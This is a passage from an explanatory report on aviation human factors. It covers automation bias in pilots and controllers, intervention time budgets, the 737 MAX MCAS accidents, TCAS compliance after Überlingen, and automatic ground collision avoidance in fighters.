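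Explanations do not always make people worse at catching errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside aviation, found that people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved reliance overall, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Zhang, the Hanover study's lead author, reported in a thesis that common explanations based on a model's input features did not effectively reduce overreliance among lay users either.

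Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than other people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts doing tasks that matched their jobs, and among the nine that found bias, the evidence was much weaker in those that also used such experts. Many of the other studies used online workers, who had little stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. It is fair to criticise the research for this, but some of the strongest evidence of automation bias comes from airline pilots.

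### Pilots and wrong advice

In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire message while the engine's other instruments read normally. Pilots shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. In a follow-up published in 2001, automation bias persisted even with a second pilot in the crew, and display prompts to verify the automated information had no measurable effect. These experiments show how strongly a false alert can affect professionals, but the effect of an explanation was not tested because the automation was conventional and gave none with its message.

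*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on computer-assisted pathology, credits Mosier and Skitka with introducing the concept of automation bias. Later research has broadly supported the concept, but the size of the effect remains unsettled. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that people in settings such as aviation have both missed problems that conventional automation failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. It also finds that the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared US military cadets with the general public, both groups switched to wrong AI advice less than 10% of the time. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on whether time pressure worsens the bias as mixed, so a designer can't assume that the short explanation in the emergency descent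 is either safer or more dangerous than the long one.

*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, describes a NASA experiment in which 12 airline pilots acted as ground dispatchers. In each of six scenarios, they had to find diversion airports for six aircraft. A planning tool recommended airports using a risk algorithm, not machine learning. In some scenarios it also gave the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, and in others it gave both that chance and the reasons for its recommendation. Pilots could always look up the underlying information.

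The more the tool explained, the more pilots trusted it and agreed with it, and the less they checked its recommendations or explored alternatives. Sadler and colleagues saw this as confirmation that transparency helps people rely on automation, but their experiment included no wrong advice to catch, because the tool always recommended the airport it had calculated to be best. Less checking saves time when the advice is good, but it also removes a defence against bad advice. Pilots did check more when the risk was high, which suggests they weren't following the tool blindly.

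The Hanover study by Zhang and colleagues did include wrong advice, although it used a scoring formula rather than machine learning. With every recommendation, the tablet displayed the criteria behind it and highlighted in yellow or red any that an airport barely met or failed to meet. Pilots could see some of the reasoning, yet most of those who had only recommendations still overlooked the traffic. Nobody received recommendations without the highlights, so the study cannot show whether the explanation helped or hurt.

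The study also shows that acceptance can be a misleading measure of an assistant's influence. In the heart-attack scenario, the assistant recommended Casablanca, and the researchers expected resistance because pilots in their focus group had preferred to stay in Europe. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI support, so those who followed the advice would probably have gone there anyway.

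Pilots who had used the tablet in normal flight and then received recommendations decided an average of 82 seconds faster in that scenario than those who received only recommendations. The statistical evidence is weak, but the pilots' remarks suggest a reason. Many had already picked Casablanca as their emergency destination, so the recommendation confirmed their own plan, while pilots without a plan had to check the recommendation first.

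One limitation is that each pilot flew alone. A colleague might have mentioned the traffic at Hanover, though the earlier work with two-pilot crews gives little reason to expect this.

### Controllers and explained solutions

MAHALO, a project in SESAR, the EU's air traffic management research programme, tested machine-learning advice on working controllers. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports results from 32 of the 34 controllers recruited in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts, in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close together. Some weeks later, the same controllers supervised an AI agent that proposed a heading change for one of the aircraft.

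The researchers tested three kinds of advice: one imitated the individual controller, one imitated the group, and one came from a system optimised without regard to controllers' habits. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller, so they based the individual advice on patterns in that controller's earlier solutions. They also varied the explanation. Controllers saw the proposed heading alone, with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, or with the diagram and a written reason. Each controller experienced all nine combinations, in two traffic scenarios.

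More explanation had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded. Any trend was towards a less favourable response. The written reason included the separation that the advice aimed for, which seems to have helped controllers see when they disagreed. In one scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers who already preferred a similar separation typically left the advised separation unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. This result comes from one of many subgroup comparisons, so it may be partly due to chance. Westin and colleagues conclude that a better understanding of a system need not increase agreement with it, and that the aim should be an informed decision.

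That is a sensible aim, but the experiment could not test whether explanations help controllers catch errors, because none of its conditions used deliberately unsafe advice. The advice only sometimes differed from what controllers preferred. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, mentions poorly functioning automation only as a "thought experiment".

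The results from Cartocci and colleagues look more favourable to explanations. They gave 11 expert and 10 student controllers solutions from a genetic algorithm. This kind of algorithm improves candidate solutions by repeatedly selecting and recombining them, and is not machine learning. When heatmaps explained the solutions, both groups had a lower mental workload, measured from brain activity, and were more willing to adopt the system. The researchers did not set out to test whether controllers noticed bad solutions. The lower workload could mean that the heatmaps made checking easier or that the controllers checked less.

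An ongoing British study provides better evidence that controllers can use an explanation to find fault with a software agent's decisions. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers comment aloud as they watched two agents direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon optimises the routes of many aircraft together, so neither is a learned system. For a selected aircraft, the display marked the other traffic that the agent treated as relevant, and Falcon's display also showed its planned routes.

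The controllers spotted several poor decisions. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a potential conflict because a faster one was behind it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots, which the controllers considered "basically nothing". The display let them trace Hawk's caution to this misjudgement. They also noticed that Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation, but they could not work out why. They found Falcon's fuller display harder to interpret.

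These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues report no counts and did not test a version without the displays for comparison. The controllers were also there to criticise the agents and had no traffic of their own to manage. A busy controller might not have noticed the 12 knots. Still, unlike a list of the model's internal weights, a display of the relevant aircraft matches what controllers already look for and makes a missing or irrelevant aircraft easy to see.

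### Letting operators reason first

None of these experiments compares how well professionals catch a learned system's mistakes with and without explanations. Until one does, designers have good reason not to rely on explanations alone and to look for ways to keep operators thinking independently of the advice.

Several of the Hanover pilots suggested withholding the recommendation until they had made their own choice. One compared this to captains asking for the first officer's view before giving their own, because a first officer who hears the captain's choice may simply agree. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments outside aviation in which this kind of delay reduced overreliance, but users disliked it and had no help while deciding. Pilots also proposed setting their own criteria before seeing any recommendation. The tablet already let them edit its criteria, and one pilot reconsidered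 his decision after trying and failing to make it recommend his preferred airport.

Another option is to show operators which actions are safe and let them choose. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, describe displays that mark headings, speeds or route points that would cause a conflict. The control centre at Maastricht, which handles high-altitude traffic, introduced such a display in 2024. Controllers work out the solution themselves, so there is no single recommendation to accept too readily. Zou and colleagues say that studies have found these displays effective, but that controllers using them often miss the most efficient solution. They developed a route-planning algorithm based on the same idea, without machine learning, but did not test whether controllers understand it better. The displays can also omit important information, just as a recommendation can.

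In the hydraulic failure, the crew has time to think before seeing the tablet's advice. The tablet could show both airports with their stopping margins, prompt the pilots to choose, and only then recommend Northfield. If they had chosen Westhaven because it is closer, they would have a specific difference to discuss. In the smoke-filled descent there may be no time for this, and the crew will do better if they have already agreed where they would land in an emergency.

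## Giving the operator the time and means to intervene

An operator who realises that a system is wrong still has to act before the situation becomes unrecoverable. A crew choosing where to divert may have many minutes, but if an AI system is steering the aircraft, the crew may have only seconds to intervene. The designer therefore has to calculate the total time an intervention takes and compare it with the time available.

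### A time budget

The failure first has to show itself. The operator then notices it, works out what is wrong, and decides on an action and carries it out. Finally, the aircraft or the traffic has to respond. The intervention succeeds only if:

*t*(show) + *t*(notice) + *t*(diagnose) + *t*(act) + *t*(respond) < *t*(available)

Suppose a camera-based landing system steers the autopilot instead of only displaying guidance. At 330 feet, its neural network mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway and turns the aircraft towards it. Airliners are queuing on the taxiway, so the crew must stop the descent by 100 feet. The aircraft is descending at 700 feet a minute, so they have about 20 seconds. This example, including its timing, is invented.

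| Step | Original design | Change | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure shows | 3 s | A monitor compares the guidance with GPS | 1 s |
| The pilots notice | 2 s | None | 2 s |
| They diagnose it | 8 s | One alert: "Guidance unreliable, go around" | 3 s |
| They decide and act | 4 s | One button disconnects the guidance and starts the go-around | 2 s |
| The aircraft stops descending | 5 s | None | 5 s |
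| Total | 22 s | | 13 s |

With the original design, the crew stop the descent two seconds late and about 23 feet too low. The faster monitor alone would recover those two seconds but leave no margin. The alert saves the most time. The pilots can act on it without a full diagnosis because a go-around is the right response whether the fault is in the camera, the network or the autopilot. When the right response depends on the cause, the alert has to identify the cause or the pilots need time to find it.

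These time savings have drawbacks. A monitor with one second of data will probably raise more false alarms than one with three, and each could lead to an unnecessary go-around. Accidentally pressing a button is also worse if the button does two things at once. It may be better to prevent the failure, for example by programming the system to reject any change of landing target below 500 feet.

Designers also need to know how much response times vary. Suppose response times for the revised design are normally distributed, with an average of 13 seconds and a standard deviation of three seconds. About one intervention in 100 would then take longer than 20 seconds. To reduce that to one in 1,000 with the same standard deviation, the average would have to be under 11 seconds. Real response times tend to have a long tail of slow responses, so the proportion over 20 seconds would probably be higher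 in practice.

Controllers usually take longer than pilots to carry out an intervention, because they have to find a gap on the radio frequency, give the instruction and hear the pilot read it back before the aircraft starts to turn. They therefore need an earlier warning.

### How long people take when they are startled

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is realising that events do not match what one expected, and it can happen without any noise. Both lengthen the time an operator needs between noticing a problem and acting on it. Thackray's 1988 review for the FAA, *Performance Recovery Following Startle*, drew on laboratory experiments in which people recovered simple movements within seconds but did worse on some mental tasks for around half a minute. A startled pilot may therefore be able to operate the controls well before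 being able to work out what action is needed.

Sometimes the operator never notices the alert. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), Dehais and colleagues had 28 general aviation pilots make two landings in a simulator. All of them noticed an alarm that sounded during an otherwise normal landing. When it sounded while they were dealing with windshear, a sudden change in the wind, 11 did not report it or react appropriately. An average noticing time calculated only from pilots who noticed the alarm would leave out these failures.

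Surprise also makes responses less consistent. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots emergencies that they regularly practised. When the emergencies came in the familiar way, the pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly. A designer who relies on response times from pilots who know what is coming will underestimate both the average response time and how much it varies.

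After a US Airways Airbus lost thrust in both engines over New York in 2009 and its crew landed it on the Hudson River, investigators had pilots try to reach a runway in a simulator instead. The pilots knew what would happen and turned back at once, and about half of their attempts succeeded. The investigators also tried one run with a 35-second delay, to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, and it failed. A single run proves little, but the example shows how much a conclusion about whether the crew could have reached a runway can depend on the delay that investigators assume.

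All this evidence comes from conventional aircraft and laboratory tasks. A learned system could plausibly cause longer delays because the operator may not understand how it fails, but this is a guess until someone measures it.

### Controls that work under pressure

New kinds of control can lengthen the fourth step. In August 2026 the FAA was consulting on *Controls for Flightdeck Systems*, a draft advisory circular that would replace guidance from 2011. It covers touchscreens and speech recognition as well as switches and knobs. Manufacturers do not have to follow it. *FAA Updates Cockpit-Control Guidance for Touchscreens, Voice Commands* (Ryan, 2026) reports one of the draft's examples, a speech system that recognises 93% of words but carries out only 65% of commands.

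If a system has a 93% chance of recognising each word and needs all six words of a command, its chance of success is 0.93 to the sixth power, or about 65%. About one command in eight would then fail twice in a row. At four seconds per attempt, two failures would take eight seconds, twice what the original landing design allowed for deciding and acting. The one-in-eight figure assumes that failures are independent, but stress, fatigue and cockpit noise affect recognition and would still be present at the second attempt.

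The draft therefore treats the command success rate as the more useful measure, though it sets no minimum. Pilots should always have a manual control for the same function, and it should take precedence over speech. Emergency functions should not be buried in menus. Touchscreens should give pilots somewhere to steady their hands, because turbulence can make a small button very hard to hit. The FAA also wants applicants to consider gloves, interruptions, use of the non-dominant hand and the incapacitation of one pilot. However, the draft does not cover how controls behave when other systems have failed, which is when the crew may need them most.

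EASA's 2024 Concept Paper covers conversation between people and machines in more detail. The table lists the main objectives on interaction, errors and failures. The last column, which is an interpretation, gives the step in the budget that each objective affects most.

| Objective | What the system should do | Step affected |
|---|---|---|
| HF-11 to HF-13 | Detect that the operator has misunderstood it, and resolve the misunderstanding | Diagnose |
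| HF-14 | Avoid interrupting the operator's other conversations and tasks | Notice |
| HF-18 | Ignore unintentional gestures | Act |
| HF-21 | Let the operator turn off natural speech and use something else | Act |
| HF-24 | Combine or change modes of interaction to suit the task and situation | Notice |
| HF-26 | Minimise the errors that its own design encourages | Diagnose and act |
| HF-28 to HF-30 | Tolerate operators' errors, help detect them and report them efficiently | Act |
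| HF-31 | Diagnose a failure and present the relevant information | Diagnose |
| HF-32 | Propose a solution | Act |
| HF-33 | Help the operator carry it out | Act |

Under HF-21, the system has to offer more than a mute button. It needs another way to communicate, and it has to confirm that this is working, because the operator still needs the information that the voice provided. Under HF-25, the system should also adapt its mode of interaction automatically to the operator's workload or stress. EASA suggests that it should at first propose the change and let the operator refuse. This gives the operator one more thing to answer during an emergency, though an unannounced change in where information appears could be worse.

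Resolving a misunderstanding by conversation also takes time. EASA's suggestions for HF-13 include repeating the message with more emphasis, asking for clarification and explaining the reasons for the message. That could work well in cruise, but in the landing example one exchange might take all the time available. For urgent messages, a fixed phrase and a physical control seem safer.

### Managing errors and failures

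EASA expects AI to change the kinds of errors people make. Operators may omit a task because they think the system is doing it. They may also accept a wrong output without examining it, which EASA thinks will become more likely as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and then 2B. Slips, such as pressing the wrong button, will matter more because operators will have to acknowledge and approve more of what the system does. The older rule on error management, in CS 25.1302, excludes errors of manual flying skill, so a designer who relies on it alone could overlook some of these errors.

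One of EASA's suggestions for HF-29 is to show or read back an input before the system acts on it, so that the operator can correct it. This is sensible when a pilot enters a new altitude, but an urgent override should not need confirmation, for example when a pilot presses "disconnect" 150 feet above a taxiway. Designers should add a confirmation only where a mistaken input would be worse than a late one. Cases where the override itself is the danger need a different approach.

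The objectives on failures, HF-31 to HF-34, cover much of the sequence from diagnosis to action, but some of EASA's suggested ways of meeting them seem better suited to situations that aren't urgent. Under HF-32, operators should be told when the system is expected to return to normal and where to seek support, which is more useful to an airline's operations centre than to a crew on final approach. None of these objectives sets a limit in seconds, so the applicant has to work out the time available to respond to each failure.

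HF-31 also depends on the system detecting its own failure. The landing network in the example reports a taxiway as a runway, and the system cannot detect that error without an independent check. EASA's objective SRM-02 covers the risks that remain because nobody can fully explain or assure the model. For these, EASA suggests monitoring the output and handing over to a conventional backup. Where relevant, it also suggests letting operators switch off the AI function so that wrong outputs do not distract them.

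### What MCAS did, and what pilots knew

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, safety depended on the pilots quickly countering a fault in a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The main source here is a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, which predates the final accident reports.

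Boeing found that the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on the previous 737, tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, and a high reading from just one of the two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

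MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning. On both accident flights it followed its written rules, but a sensor was giving it a false reading.

Pilots had been told almost nothing about MCAS. According to the US House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX (2020), the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep differences from the older 737 small, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. Pilots had a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", and Boeing expected them to recognise an MCAS fault as one.

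In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered an expanded version of that procedure. It described what pilots might experience after a false sensor reading and included an instruction to leave the stabiliser cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The second crew therefore had more information than the first.

### The assumption about pilots

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. If the movement continued, Boeing assumed they would follow the runaway stabiliser procedure from memory. FAA guidance supported this by telling manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces, so those forces would not last for any significant time.

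Boeing assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly to an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight, so it classed the event as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined how much protection the design needed. The assumption therefore allowed Boeing to justify a less robust system, which made the pilots' response more important.

Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in an engineering simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement, so the test left out the alerts that the same fault would trigger.

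The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Most people would expect a surprised airline pilot to take longer than a test pilot who was evaluating a particular function.

### What the crews faced

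On the flight before the first crash, another crew met the same fault in the same Lion Air aircraft and survived. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. At lift-off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and continued for the whole flight. Airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned the stabiliser cutout switches off. When he turned them on again, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched them off and left them off. The crew completed three checklists and trimmed by hand until landing.

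Lion Air flight 610 took off on 29 October 2018 with the same aircraft but a different crew. They had the same sensor difference, stick shaker and instrument disagreement, and they asked air traffic control for their altitude and speed. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. They trimmed the nose back up, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The crew countered it each time, but not fully the last few times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

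On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right. The stick shaker started, the instruments disagreed and a master caution light came on. MCAS then moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. The captain began trimming the nose back up about 12 seconds after that movement began. He may have noticed it and pulled on the column well before then, but his retrimming was not immediate. It only partly corrected the movement, and MCAS activated again.

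The crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently turned them off, which was the right action. But the nose was still trimmed too far down, and the switches disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Ethiopia's preliminary report records the first officer saying that the manual trim was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the data show two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were on again. MCAS activated five seconds later, the nose dropped, and all 157 people on board died.

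The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots' responses. It also compared the accidents with Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose a blocked airspeed sensor.

The 2019 report barely addresses whether the pilots should have done better. In later comments on Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB argued that appropriate crew management under the existing procedures would have let them recover the aircraft. That may be right, and the earlier Lion Air flight shows that recovery was possible, but a safety case needs more than the possibility of a good response. If three crews meet a fault and only one recovers, the designer cannot treat pilots as a reliable safeguard, whatever mistakes the other two made.

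### What carries over to AI

A simulator test of an AI system should introduce the cause of a failure and let all its symptoms follow, including those in other systems. For the landing network, this means feeding it the images that lead it to the taxiway, along with the air traffic control calls and other alerts that would occur on a real approach. Simply moving the aircraft sideways would reproduce only one symptom, as Boeing's tests did.

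Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but the override didn't last, and the cutout switches that stopped MCAS permanently also disabled the electric trim they needed. An AI system that resumes its original plan a few seconds after an operator corrects it would create the same problem. The correction should hold until the operator cancels it, unless there is a strong reason otherwise, and switching the system off should leave the aircraft or the traffic in a state that a person can manage.

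Engineers could have found the main weakness of MCAS by reading its design, which let a single sensor trigger it repeatedly, but they cannot rely on finding a neural network's weaknesses this way. The MAX crews had too many alerts, whereas a learned system that gives a wrong output with high confidence may produce none. Noticing the failure, the first step of the time budget, could then take much longer than diagnosing it. Better alerting would therefore help less with AI than it would have with MCAS.

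### What changed afterwards

In November 2020, the FAA approved modifications and new pilot training that let US airlines fly the MAX again, as described in the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and cannot push the nose down further than pilots can counter with the column. As a result, much less depends on how quickly the pilots respond.

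The NTSB had made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019:

- A-19-10 to A-19-12: reassess assumptions about immediate pilot response, taking all the alerts into account, for the MAX and then for other large aeroplanes, and notify foreign regulators.
- A-19-13 and A-19-14: develop methods for validating such assumptions, then write them into the rules and guidance.
- A-19-15 and A-19-16: develop standards for tools that help pilots identify the most important failure, then require those tools.

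Congress addressed similar points in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Its most relevant provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The manufacturer must base those assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and account for the scientific consensus among human factors experts.

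However, this ban takes effect only the day after the FAA issues certain regulations that the Act calls for, and the text published in April 2026 gives no date. Other provisions are already in force. The FAA must independently review a manufacturer's proposals for pilot training, and until it has decided on the training, manufacturers may not offer airlines rebates that depend on how much training pilots will need.

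Since 27 December 2022, the Act has also required any new type of large aeroplane to have an alerting system that distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritise their actions. Certification applications submitted before the Act are exempt. For the MAX, the U.S. Code instead requires approved safety enhancements. Newly built aircraft must have them from one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, and all MAX aircraft in operation must have them from three years after.

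Abbott (2021) reported in *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* that the FAA was starting a literature review on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. She also listed recommendations from an international panel of aviation authorities that the FAA establish appropriate recognition and reaction times and review its use of three seconds in tests with the aircraft out of trim. Holder (2024) described a further FAA project on design standards for advanced alerting systems, planned from mid-2024 to late 2025.

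In 2024, the FAA issued a rule standardising safety assessments for the systems on large aeroplanes, including flight controls, and revised its circular on those assessments. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency also examines manufacturers' human factors assumptions, including pilot response times, more widely than before. In 2023, GAMA, an aircraft manufacturers' association, published 15 recommendations drawn from the MAX reports, and in 2024 it published a method for predicting crew errors.

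But the two most relevant circulars are old. The FAA's 2026 draft on controls still lists the 2013 circular on equipment for flight crews and the 2010 circular on alerting. Manufacturers will therefore have to measure how many seconds a surprised crew needs. The Act's response-time provision is also limited to airliners with 30 or more passenger seats and their cargo versions, so it would not apply to air traffic controllers' AI tools or to a landing system for light aircraft.

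## Deciding when the system should act without the operator

The MAX crews needed a better way to stop MCAS, but an override can also let an operator stop a system that is acting correctly, or delay it until it is too late. For each automatic system, designers should therefore compare the harm an override would prevent with the harm it would cause.

### The decision rule

An override makes the operation safer only if:

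*e* × *c* × *H*(error) > (1 − *e*) × *b* × *H*(blocked)

Here, *e* is the share of the system's actions that are wrong, and *c* is the share of those that the operator would correct in time. *b* is the share of right actions that the operator would block or delay. *H*(error) is the average harm that a correction prevents, and *H*(blocked) is the average harm from blocking or delaying a right action.

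Suppose a system flies an avoiding manoeuvre by itself whenever two aircraft get too close. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Wrong manoeuvres | Right manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| Number out of 10,000 | 20 | 9,980 |
| Share the operator would override | 50% | 5% |
| Overrides | 10 | 499 |
| Effect of each override | Prevents a collision 1 time in 10 | Causes a collision 1 time in 100 |
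| Total effect | 1 collision prevented | About 5 collisions caused |

These operators are quite good, catching half of the errors and leaving 95% of the right manoeuvres alone. The override still causes about four more collisions than it prevents, because there are so many right manoeuvres to block. It would prevent as many collisions as it causes if the system were wrong about 1% of the time, or if operators blocked only about 1% of right manoeuvres.

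A pilot can block a system without meaning to. If the system waits for the pilot to act, a startled pilot who does nothing for ten seconds has much the same effect as one who refuses. Designers can avoid this delay and still keep the pilot's override by having the system act unless the pilot stops it.

### TCAS and the collision at Überlingen

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners around the world must carry, leaves it to the pilots to act. It is conventional software that tracks nearby aircraft by their transponders. When two aircraft are on course to collide, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to change or limit the rate of climb or descent. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

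According to *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011), the designers assumed that the pilot would wait five seconds, accelerate at a quarter of *g* and then follow the instruction exactly. An aircraft in level flight would therefore reach a typical instructed climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute after about eight seconds.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing cargo plane were converging at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on board died.

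The controller did not know what TCAS had instructed. His order for the other aircraft to descend would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but the Boeing was already descending on TCAS's instruction. *AIRHILT* (2025) cites the collision as the reason that TCAS instructions must always take precedence over a controller's. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, requires crews to follow TCAS immediately, even when a controller says otherwise. Aviation has thus already removed the controller's ability to override the system, but pilots can still override it because they normally fly the manoeuvre themselves.

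### How often pilots follow TCAS

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic control across Europe, has used radar data to measure how pilots respond to TCAS instructions. *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data* (Drozdowski, 2020) presented results from a year of flights in core European airspace, covering 1,184 cases according to Air Freight News. FlightGlobal reported that, eight seconds after the first instruction, pilots were following it correctly in 38% of cases, had not followed it in nearly 24%, and were moving in the opposite direction in 33%.

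Eight seconds is a strict test for some aircraft. One descending at 1,500 feet a minute when TCAS instructed it to climb would need about 11 seconds, even if its pilot responded exactly as the designers assumed. But timing can't explain all of the result, because compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the instruction lasted, and about half of pilots did not reach the required rate even with a generous margin.

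Pilots report better compliance than the radar analysis found. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarised in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, they reported not following 15% of instructions and doing the opposite in 6%. Some may not have realised they had responded wrongly, and the radar analysis may have counted some slow responses as opposite ones. The most common reason for not following an instruction, at 45%, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. That can be a good reason, but the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft or may not know which way the other crew is about to go.

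Older figures are no better. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL finding that about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. The 2011 paper cites a study in which 64% of responses were in the right direction but too slow or too weak, and 23% were in the opposite direction. These studies used different methods, so they don't establish a trend. The newest published rates appear to be in EUROCONTROL's *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022). *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, an online summary revised in March 2025, still relies on the radar study. IATA planned to add measures of TCAS responses to its shared flight-data dashboard for airlines in 2025, which should eventually provide better data.

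In the decision rule, *b* is large for TCAS, but nobody has a good estimate of *H*(blocked). EUROCONTROL acknowledged that its radar study was "not well placed" to show whether ignoring TCAS made flights less safe. Most ignored instructions do not end in a collision, partly because the other crew may respond. But when EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 losses of separation in 2015, seven were in the most serious category, and in two of those a crew had not followed TCAS. The reviewers concluded that only "Providence" had prevented a collision.

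Analysts can include pilots' behaviour in their estimates of risk, as *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) does. Suppose, with invented figures, that following every instruction would cut the risk of collision to 5% of the risk without TCAS. If pilots ignore one instruction in five, and an ignored instruction gives no protection, the remaining risk is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 100% = 24%, nearly five times as high with the same software. According to the paper, a pilot may also be unable to follow vertical, horizontal and speed instructions at once, so adding another type of instruction can make pilots less likely to respond to any one of them.

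The Airbus A380 and A350 can fly a TCAS collision-avoidance manoeuvre automatically, without waiting for the pilot to act. 50SkyShades reports that Airbus chose this design partly because it feared that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. Pilots can still disconnect the autopilot, but a slow response no longer delays the manoeuvre. This seems better than relying on pilots to react faster. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of TCAS instructions in congested airspace.

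### Fighters that pull up by themselves

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9*g* over Arizona. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded, and his instructor radioed him three times. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in about three seconds, which is less time than TCAS allows a conscious pilot to react.

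Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, its performance and stored terrain data to predict a collision, then commands a 5*g* pull at the last moment. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that it contains no machine learning and acts later than a human pilot would. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that intervened earlier would disrupt their work and lose their trust. Engineers call such an early intervention a "nuisance". *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a recovery should be "timely and aggressive".

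A system that acts by itself can wait longer than one that only warns. Suppose a fighter is descending at 500 feet a second and can accelerate upwards at 4*g*, the 5*g* pull less gravity. In a simplified calculation, the height it needs to stop descending is:

*v*² / 2*a* = 500² / (2 × 129) ≈ 970 feet

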